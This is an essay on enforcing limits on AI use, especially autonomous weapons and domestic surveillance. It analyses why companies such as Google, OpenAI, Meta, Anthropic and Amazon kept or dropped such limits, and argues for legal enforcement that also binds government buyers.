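# When AI companies' self-restraint fails: the case for outside enforcement of limits on AI use

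## Who can set and enforce a limit on how AI is used

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build general-purpose AI models and sell access to customers of every kind, from schools to armies. The same model can draft a letter or rank targets for an air strike, so the developers have announced purposes for which nobody may use it. A use boundary is a rule, set by a developer or anyone else, that bars the use of an AI system for a stated purpose. It is a voluntary commitment if a company announces it for itself and can withdraw it without legal penalty. Several companies have withdrawn such commitments, including Google, which pledged in 2018 to keep its AI out of weapons. External enforcement means that a body the bound party does not control detects and punishes breaches.

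Most of the argument concerns two uses of AI, autonomous weapon systems and mass domestic surveillance. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Mass domestic surveillance is the large-scale collection or analysis of data on a country's own residents without individual suspicion. The likely user of both is a government. In the United States it is often the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the government now calls the Department of War. A wider group of civilian uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, can also do serious harm through error. They are called high-risk uses where a law places special duties on them for that reason.

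The case for enforcement rests on the state's power to punish. The main objection is that the state is often the user of AI and may itself misuse it.

### Six places for a use boundary

A developer can set a limit by training its model to refuse certain requests. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the intended values of Anthropic's Claude models and a few "hard constraints", actions that the model should never take whatever the argument for them, such as helping with a biological weapons attack. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains comparable red lines against, among other things, war crimes and the creation of nuclear weapons. The major advantage of a refusal is that it comes before the harm, but the developer alone decides what the model refuses and can retrain it. Askell and Carlsmith expect their document to change in important ways, concede that the model's behaviour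 may fall short of it, and exclude some models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses. Breaches come to light mainly through the developer's own testing, and no penalty follows. A large buyer can also ask for a more compliant model. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates"; OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that this was a draft and that the final contract does not contain the phrase.

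The most familiar limits on AI use are in a company's usage policy, its published terms on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to develop weapons or to track people without their consent, and it requires a qualified person to review decisions on matters such as credit or employment. The company's own Safeguards Team looks for breaches and responds with measures ranging from a warning to the loss of access. Anthropic can rewrite the terms at will. Its latest version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks such changes. Anthropic can also relax the terms for a government customer if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies as an example. Nobody outside punishes the company if it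 overlooks a breach or deletes a rule. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 comparison of AI governance regimes, finds that self-reporting, with no outside verification, is the only form of accountability for the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments in general.

A contract binds both supplier and customer, but it binds the US government less tightly than an ordinary customer, which cannot change the terms alone. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that the government can end a contract for its own convenience or direct changes to it, while a supplier that objects must usually keep performing and claim money later. Many of the AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which lie outside the main procurement rules, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. Under an "any lawful use" term, the government may use a model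 for anything the law does not forbid. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put such a term into its AI contracts within 180 days. Tillipman points out that the government is then the first to interpret what is lawful, and often the only one to do so at the moment of use.

A supplier's ability to detect breaches of a contract depends on how much it can see of the way its models are used. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promises to run its models only in the cloud and to check for breaches with its own classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. Classifiers may work for requests that pass through OpenAI's servers, but the company can learn little from them about what officers later do with an answer. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026), Gantt writes that Anthropic almost certainly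 cannot monitor some classified uses at all. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an air strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI names termination of the agreement as its remedy for a breach, but Tillipman objects that the forbidden use has already happened by then.

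A department can also bind itself. The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapon systems before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, as are semi-autonomous weapons, which include weapons that find and rank targets as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. But every reviewer works for the department, the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and the department can reissue the directive, as it did in 2023. The Harvard Law School International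 Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate, and that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

A statute is harder to undo because only the legislature can amend or repeal it, which in the United States ordinarily takes both houses of Congress and the president's signature. Congress usually legislates on military matters through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Legislators decide whether a regulator, an inspector general or the injured person, through a lawsuit, looks for breaches. They also choose the penalty, which can be a fine, damages, prison or, for a government agency, a court order or the loss of funds. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should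 Set Military AI Rules* that only legislation creates constraints that outlast a change of supplier or president. A statute may still fail to set a strict limit, because legislators can write exemptions and older laws may not cover new techniques. An analysis from the University of Oxford finds significant gaps in existing law on AI-enabled domestic surveillance, and anything that falls into those gaps counts as lawful use.

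Finally, a treaty can set a limit. Its member states can amend it only together, though most treaties let a member leave after giving notice. If the treaty provides for inspectors, they look for breaches; otherwise the members monitor one another. Penalties are diplomatic or economic and depend on other governments' willingness to impose them. The treaty does not bind states that never joined. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that binding, if imperfect, treaty regimes cover nuclear applications, aviation and pathogen research, and that AI has no equivalent.

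### Why a company drops a limit it would rather keep

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell similar AI models to the same buyers, and each must decide whether to keep a limit on how its models are used. The figures below are invented yearly earnings.

| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 0, B earns 120 |
| **A drops the limit** | A earns 120, B earns 0 | A earns 45, B earns 45 |

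If B keeps the limit, A earns 60 by keeping it and 120 by dropping it. If B drops the limit, A earns nothing by keeping it and 45 by dropping it. A therefore earns more by dropping it in either case, by 60 in the first and 45 in the second, and the same holds for B. So both drop the limit, and each earns 45 instead of the 60 it would have earned if both had kept it. This can happen even if neither firm is greedy or careless, as long as each doubts that the other will keep the limit.

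People inside the companies have described their position in similar terms. Gantt quotes Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" when he explained why the company had weakened a safety policy. Tillipman reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to expect at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

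The example leaves out reputation and repeated dealings, both of which can help hold a limit in place. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that a reputation for trustworthiness has market value, perhaps enough to cover the lost contracts. Downloads of Claude did rise after Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. A firm that earned more than 45 from such goodwill by being the only one to keep the limit would keep it even after its rival dropped out, though each firm would still be tempted to break it first. If the firms meet year after year, each can also threaten to abandon the limit for good once the other does. A breach then brings an extra 60 once and costs 15 in every later year, so the threat works only if a firm values next year's earnings at 80 per cent or more of this year's. Each firm must also be able to see what the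 other is doing, which is unlikely in classified work because of secrecy.

A fine changes the sum more reliably. Let a regulator impose a fine F on a firm that drops the limit, and let p be the probability that the regulator finds the breach and punishes it. Dropping now costs p × F on average. To make keeping the limit the better move whatever the rival does, that cost must exceed the larger of the two gains:

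p × F > 60

F must exceed 200 if p is 0.3, and 1,200 if p is only 0.05. A fine that is too small can leave only one of the two firms keeping the limit. If the expected cost of the fine is 50, which is between 45 and 60, a firm does best to drop the limit when its rival keeps it and to keep the limit when its rival drops it, so one firm will likely keep it while the other drops it.

A government that wants a limit removed can do more than switch suppliers. The US government, for instance, can designate a company a supply chain risk, which bars its products from some or all defence work. Rozenshtein describes this power as one meant for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon used it against Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to give up two contractual limits, and a federal judge overturned the designation that August. The Pentagon is also the federal government's biggest purchaser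 of technology, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) observes that the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems.

Suppose the state takes 100 from any firm that keeps the limit. If two firms both keep it, each now loses 40 instead of earning 60. The gain from dropping it rises to 160 if the rival keeps the limit and to 145 if it does not, and at p = 0.3 a fine would have to exceed 533 to outweigh the larger gain. Before, both firms were better off if both kept the limit. Once the punishment for keeping it exceeds 15, both are better off if both drop it, so an industry agreement to keep the limit would protect only the public, which is not a party to it. If the buyer also runs the inspectorate, it has no reason to look for breaches that it asked for, so p falls towards zero and no fine is large enough to deter them.

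Enforcement can still work, but the rule has to bind the buyer. A law could forbid the agency itself to use AI for the stated purpose, so that it matters less whether the supplier holds to its limits. A law could also stop the buyer from punishing a supplier over those limits, which would bring the required deterrent back down to 60. Schneier and Sanders ask for both new legal restrictions on military activities that the public finds unacceptable and stronger legal protections around procurement.

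### Self-regulation under threat of law

The two-firm example illustrates a problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people or firms with a shared interest often fail to act on it, because each gains from the others' restraint whether or not it contributes, and that larger groups are more likely to fail. The remedy is a reward or penalty that falls on each member separately, as the fine does. Since there are only a handful of leading AI developers, they have some chance of cooperating voluntarily under Olson's theory. But a small group with much at stake also organises more easily than a large public in which each person has little at stake. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee.

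In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of graduated penalties. The regulator begins with persuasion and moves up to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally the loss of a licence only if the firm does not respond. They argue that the mild measures work because the regulator can impose severe ones, which it seldom has to do. A voluntary commitment relies on persuasion alone, with no penalties to back it up.

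Evidence from pollution control broadly supports the idea. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models firms that restrain themselves to head off legislation. It finds that American firms cut toxic releases where the threat of regulation was greater, using membership of conservation groups as a rough proxy for that threat. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studies industrial facilities under the US Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to honour a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were less likely to honour it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace deterrence. Their results suggest that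 close and even-handed inspection works better than a threat aimed at a single firm. However, inspectors can visit a factory and measure what it emits, while no outside regulator has comparable access to an AI model on a classified network.

The record for AI is shorter. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) warns that even well-meaning companies may struggle with voluntary measures that require coordinated action. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates self-regulation without independent certification the weakest. Three of the technical checks it considers cannot work under that approach because each needs a trusted third party to vouch for the result. The comparison assesses feasibility and does not measure outcomes, but it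 is consistent with the arithmetic, in which p stays low unless an outsider can inspect.

Voluntary limits may even delay the laws that would make them enforceable. Gantt makes this argument, saying that if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, nobody would have protested and no legislator would have called a hearing. The pollution model gives this argument some support, since the purpose of self-restraint in that model is to head off legislation. But Anthropic's limits drew far more attention to military AI than having no limits would have, because the company defended them in public.

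### "Society must act" and "the executive must act"

Few participants in the debate want companies to make the final decision. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) presents the military's argument that nobody can foresee future combat, so forces need flexibility, and that private firms should not dictate how a country fights. Rozenshtein criticizes the Pentagon's methods but accepts much of this argument, saying that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the air force an F-35 and then decide which missions it may fly. Gantt agrees with Anthropic's limits but argues that Anthropic should not be the one to set them.

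People can agree that the government should decide how AI may be used and still disagree about who in government should set the limit. Some want the executive to act, meaning that the president, the defence secretary or an agency under their direction sets the limit and enforces it. Others want society to act, meaning that elected representatives write the limit into law after public argument, that courts can apply it, and that it binds the executive too. An "any lawful use" term fully meets the first demand, but it meets the second only as far as the law already contains the limits that the public wants.

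The difference matters more for some uses than for others. If an employer screens job applicants with an AI model, a labour regulator in the executive branch is independent of the user and may be the best enforcer available. If the user is the army or an intelligence service, an enforcer under the same president is not independent in any useful sense. Courts are more independent of the president, but they act only when somebody brings a case, which is hard for people who cannot learn that an agency has watched them. Gantt also expects federal judges to be deeply reluctant to halt a sitting president's use of AI in military operations. Legislatures are slow and open to lobbying, and a majority may share the executive's wishes. The strongest argument for them is that they decide in public and a later defence secretary cannot cancel the result by memo.

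### Four questions for every case

Four questions apply to any use boundary, in whichever of the six places it sits.

1. Who detects a breach? In the two-firm example a fine of 1,000 fails once the chance of detection and punishment falls to 6 per cent, so a heavy penalty on paper proves little until somebody has access to the records of actual use.
2. Who punishes it, and with what? The penalty has to cost more than the breach earns, and the body that holds the power must be willing to use it against a supplier or an agency on which the country relies.
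3. Is the enforcer independent of the user? It matters who appoints the enforcer, who pays for it and who can dismiss it, and also whether the user can waive the rule.
4. Is everyone covered? A rule that binds one supplier sends the buyer to the next. The Pentagon has already deployed dozens of open-weight models, Schneier and Sanders report, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continued consent.

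## Google's 2018 weapons pledge and other company limits that were withdrawn

In June 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have also loosened their own limits, but the limits and the reasons differed, and some of the changes are easier to defend than others.

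### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 as its first major effort to obtain AI from technology firms. The military wanted software that would help analysts interpret footage from its 1,100 drones and aim air strikes against the Islamic State. Google won a contract that September. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company tried to conceal its role by working through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. Executives played down the deal as worth only $9 million, although Google expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

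The press revealed the contract in March 2018, and Google employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it. According to Fortune (2018), they also wanted Google to publish and enforce a policy of never building "warfare technology". More than 4,000 employees signed and about a dozen resigned, while over 700 academics signed a separate letter. Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff on 1 June that the contract would expire in March 2019 and that there would be no follow-up contract. But Google did not end the work early or promise to refuse other military AI contracts, and Greene's division was still pursuing a Pentagon cloud deal worth billions of dollars.

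Pichai published the company's AI principles a few days later. Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions. It listed four kinds of AI it would "not design or deploy": technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

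The pledge left much to Google's own judgment. The weapons item covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Google could have argued that this didn't include software for labelling drone footage, the product that had set off the protest. Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had helped write a protest letter from academics, thought the weapons pledge "really strong" but the surveillance one too loose. Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* quotes him asking who dictates the norm, since standards differ so much around the world. Google gave no outside body the power to answer such questions or inspect its contracts, and it said from the start that it might adapt its approach as it learned.

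### What Google removed in 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the 2018 text with three broad principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The change affected some items on the old list more than others.

| What Google would not build (2018) | What the 2025 principles contain |
|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | A similar test of benefits against foreseeable risks |
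| Weapons and other technology mainly meant to injure people | Nothing |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing |
| Technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | A promise of "appropriate human oversight" and other checks to align with the same principles |

Google therefore kept the parts that require judgment and dropped the two that an outsider could most easily have used to check a particular contract. The new document, *AI Principles*, has no list of excluded uses.

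Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks, so companies now had common standards to work with. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, and said that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security. They promised to keep assessing whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, and noted that Google's terms of use still prohibit illegal uses.

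The post did not mention the weapons and surveillance promises. When the news agency AFP asked about their disappearance, a spokesperson referred it to the post, according to Fortune (2025). The change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a political motive, but Google also had ordinary commercial reasons to want defence work, and its rivals were already moving in the same direction.

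### The 2026 agreement

Five months after the change, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to prototype AI tools. According to records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government, all four companies agreed to advise the department on its AI strategy, and the contracts anticipated refining their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible AI.

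The classified agreement followed on 27 April 2026 as an amendment to Google's existing contract. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official and the company both confirmed it. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from a report in The Information, which Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the models are not meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that the Pentagon should not use them in that way. But Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

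The clause on surveillance and weapons resembles the old pledge but is much weaker. Google's 2018 promise covered its own conduct, so it could keep the promise by declining a contract. The 2026 clause only records Google's view of what its customer should do. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports legal experts' view that the wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The reference to human oversight weakens the clause further, because it could be read as allowing even domestic mass surveillance if officials' oversight is "appropriate", a term the quoted wording does not define.

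The duty to adjust filters matters at least as much. A developer that cannot see how a classified customer uses its model can still train the model to refuse some requests, but this agreement lets the customer have that last safeguard changed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He found no such term in the public part of OpenAI's contract, which also seemed to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance. But he cautioned that OpenAI had released only a small part of the contract and that other passages might undercut the guarantee. The Intercept later found a section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, but the government had blacked out all of it. The Google papers released so far contain no such section,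 though the government has not yet produced Google's classified agreement.

Google defended the deal partly by pointing to its competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI laboratories and cloud firms that support national security. Google told Reuters that it still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

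### Why the staff protest failed the second time

Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the classified deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue.

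A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that, since 2018, layoffs had made tech workers easier to ignore and Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the deal because management never clearly announced it. Resignations continued, but with little visible effect. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a director had left over the Pentagon contracts in June, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that two researchers had left in October.

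The market had changed even more. When Google left Project Maven it risked losing revenue, but no rival was selling the Pentagon a comparable general-purpose model. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted "any lawful use" terms, and Anthropic, which had refused to drop its contract limits, was fighting the consequences in court. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* had argued in February that the leading developers should refuse together. So few firms can build the most advanced models that the Pentagon could not easily have replaced them all. The argument fits the two-firm example, in which both firms do better if both keep the limit. OpenAI reached a deal within days, and Google followed two months later.

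On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks with eight firms, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. It said that using several suppliers would keep it from depending on any one. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) observes that the arrangement also weakens each company's ability to enforce its own usage policy. If one company objects to a use, the Pentagon can move the work to another.

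### OpenAI's deleted ban and Meta's exception

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version dropped the words "military and warfare" but kept a ban on developing or using weapons, and told customers not to use the service to harm themselves or others. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change, which OpenAI had not announced. The revision log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the update only as clearer and more specific to each service.

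OpenAI first told The Intercept that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. A spokesperson then gave a more substantial reason in a statement quoted by Army Technology, saying it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" use would have allowed OpenAI's work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone also leaves room to support the command systems around a weapon, as long as nobody defines the work as weapons development.

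OpenAI has since gone well beyond cybersecurity. The usage policy it announced in October 2026, to take effect on 20 November, still forbids ordinary customers to develop, buy or use weapons. National security and intelligence work needs the company's review and approval, and OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions to its general rules. In a separate document on such partnerships, OpenAI says it will refuse uses including mass domestic surveillance and force without appropriate human judgment. But it also says that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed" and that human judgment does not require a human decision on every action a system takes. People must instead make informed decisions about matters such as the type of target and where and for how long the system may operate. The surveillance limit covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so it may add little if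 a law authorises the monitoring and constrains it in some way.

Within three years, OpenAI had replaced a short prohibition with a system of conditions, reviews and exceptions. The new text is more precise about surveillance and the use of force, but OpenAI alone decides how the conditions apply. It plans to build up precedents and share them internally, subject to its legal and security obligations.

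Meta kept its ban on military use of its Llama models but stopped applying it to everyone. Anyone may download the models, but the licence terms that Meta published for Llama 3 ban use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US government agencies and their contractors for national security work. Clegg (2024) argued in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that responsible use of open models would strengthen global security and help the United States stay ahead in AI. The terms that Meta issued for Llama 4 in 2025 repeat the general ban.

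The ban had been hard to enforce anyway. Reuters reported that same month that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not withdraw a model the researchers had already downloaded.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy limits how the company develops models, not what customers do with them. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models above certain levels of danger unless it had adequate safeguards. *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, describes this as the one promise that might have slowed the race between developers. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3 of the policy, which removed the promise to stop unilaterally.

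The new version replaced it with more disclosure and a weaker promise to delay development. Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of its safety goals, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development if its leaders judged both that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy therefore lets Anthropic continue if its leaders believe it is behind, however dangerous they think its next model may be.

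Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who spoke of competitors "blazing ahead", also cited the rapid advance of AI. His explanation is unusually useful evidence because he did not claim that the danger had shrunk or that the old safeguards had proved unnecessary. Anthropic gave up the promise because others had not made it. In the same week, the company kept its two limits on military use despite heavy pressure, so the change was not part of a general retreat. The episode suggests that a firm may defend a limit that loses it one customer but abandon one that could make it fall behind its competitors, though PauseAI goes too far in concluding that voluntary commitments are worthless.

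### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

The companies discussed so far changed their rules in public. A company can also leave a promise in place and not act on it, which is harder to see. The largest test of this concerns the commitments that the White House obtained from seven leading AI companies in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in 2024. The eight promises included testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, letting outsiders report flaws, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. None of them restricted the use of AI for weapons or surveillance.

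*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 companies on whether their public disclosures showed that they met specific criteria for each promise. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Companies have good reasons not to publish every detail of their security, and in a study of public documents, those that publish more about themselves score higher. But the public had no way to check beyond those documents either. The White House had attached no reporting format, inspection or penalty to the promises, so the scores had no formal consequences.

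A later assessment covered safety practice in general rather than the White House promises. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received grades in the D range. The institute has a position in the debate, and letter grades from a panel involve more judgment than a checklist, but both assessments found wide gaps between companies that had made similar-sounding promises.

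### Amazon's pause on police face recognition

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would stop police from using its face recognition software, Rekognition, for one year. It exempted organisations that use the software to find missing children and victims of trafficking. Researchers had found that such systems made more errors on women and people with darker skin. Amazon said it had long favoured stronger regulation and hoped the year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. IBM had left the general face recognition business on 8 June, and Microsoft announced on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law was in place.

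For a time, three large suppliers kept similar limits and publicly asked for legislation. Members of Congress introduced a bill to suspend federal use of face recognition, and the House of Representatives passed a broader police reform bill that restricted its use with body cameras, but neither became law. In May 2021 Amazon extended its pause indefinitely.

Police could still buy the technology from Clearview AI, which searches a huge collection of photographs taken from the web, and from several specialist firms. Some cities and states passed their own limits, but these varied widely and did not always last. Virginia all but banned local police from using face recognition in 2021, then allowed it again under conditions the following year.

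The pause was also narrower than it first sounded. In January 2024 the Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was starting a project using Rekognition. Amazon replied that it had not relaxed the pause, which applied to police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that the software has many other functions. That may well be correct, but only Amazon and its customer could check.

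Amazon kept to its limit better than any other company in this section. It did not drop the pause when the year ended, and no public evidence shows that Amazon broke it. But the pause affected only Amazon's customers, and Congress did not pass the law that was supposed to cover everyone else. It is hard to tell whether the companies' restraint reduced the pressure on Congress to act, as the pollution research would suggest, because Congress has also failed to pass technology laws when companies showed no restraint.

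### When changing a pledge is reasonable

A company that could never revise a pledge would be stuck with its early mistakes. Developers wrote many of these rules before they knew what their models could do or who would want to use them. Legislatures amend statutes for the same reasons, and Google and OpenAI both said, either from the start or in later versions, that they expected their rules to change. OpenAI also argues in its partnership document for deferring to governments on democratic grounds. It says that decisions about force and privacy belong to governments that are accountable to their people and act within the law, and that a small group of private actors should not decide how governments use AI.

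OpenAI's January 2024 change partly fits this reading. A ban on everything "military" could have stopped work on protecting hospitals' or power companies' software merely because a defence agency paid for it, and OpenAI kept its ban on weapons. But an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have solved that problem. OpenAI instead deleted the whole phrase without announcement and later relied on the deletion to do much more than cybersecurity. Its October 2026 revision is easier to defend because it put the approval requirement for national security work into the public policy, and OpenAI listed the change in the log.

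Meta's exception plausibly answers a security need. If foreign armies can use a downloadable model regardless of its licence, a ban that only law-abiding users obey puts a democratic government at a disadvantage. Meta also announced the exception openly and gave its reasons. However, the security argument supports giving the US government access, not giving it access without a published list of forbidden uses.

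Google's removal fits less well. The 2018 principles already allowed cybersecurity, training and rescue work with armed forces and distinguished general-purpose tools from custom ones, so the spread of general-purpose AI did not make them unworkable. Google did not argue that the weapons pledge had been a mistake, though a person who believes that democracies need the best AI for defence could honestly conclude that. It also gave no reason for dropping the surveillance item, which excluded only surveillance that violates accepted norms and would have restricted a law-abiding democracy very little.

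Anthropic was open about the role of competition in its scaling policy change, but competitive pressure does not show that the safeguard was unnecessary. Kaplan's reasoning would justify restoring the promise if every competitor had to make it too. A law could impose that requirement, which Anthropic could not do alone.

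## Anthropic and the Pentagon: limits written into a supplier's contract

In February 2026, the same week it weakened its scaling policy, Anthropic refused to lift its bans on the US military using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in California overturned one designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, so the Pentagon can still shut Anthropic out of its supply chain.

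### Two prohibitions in a usage policy

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. It reached classified systems before its rivals because Anthropic had partnered with Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified work, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what followed, based on facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute. From March 2025, national security agencies used dedicated models called Claude Gov under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. By January 2026 this policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited the two uses.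 The Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a danger when it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, or when it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

Contract documents obtained by The Intercept show how closely the two sides meant to work together. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon could brief the companies on its operations and the threats it faced, and their engineers and policy staff would join its simulated crisis exercises. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the companies kept talking about firm red lines long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". Her criticism of how the companies presented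 themselves is fair, but "autonomous systems" covers far more than weapons that choose their own targets, and the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted Anthropic's usage policy with both prohibitions in it.

### The ultimatum and the designation

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

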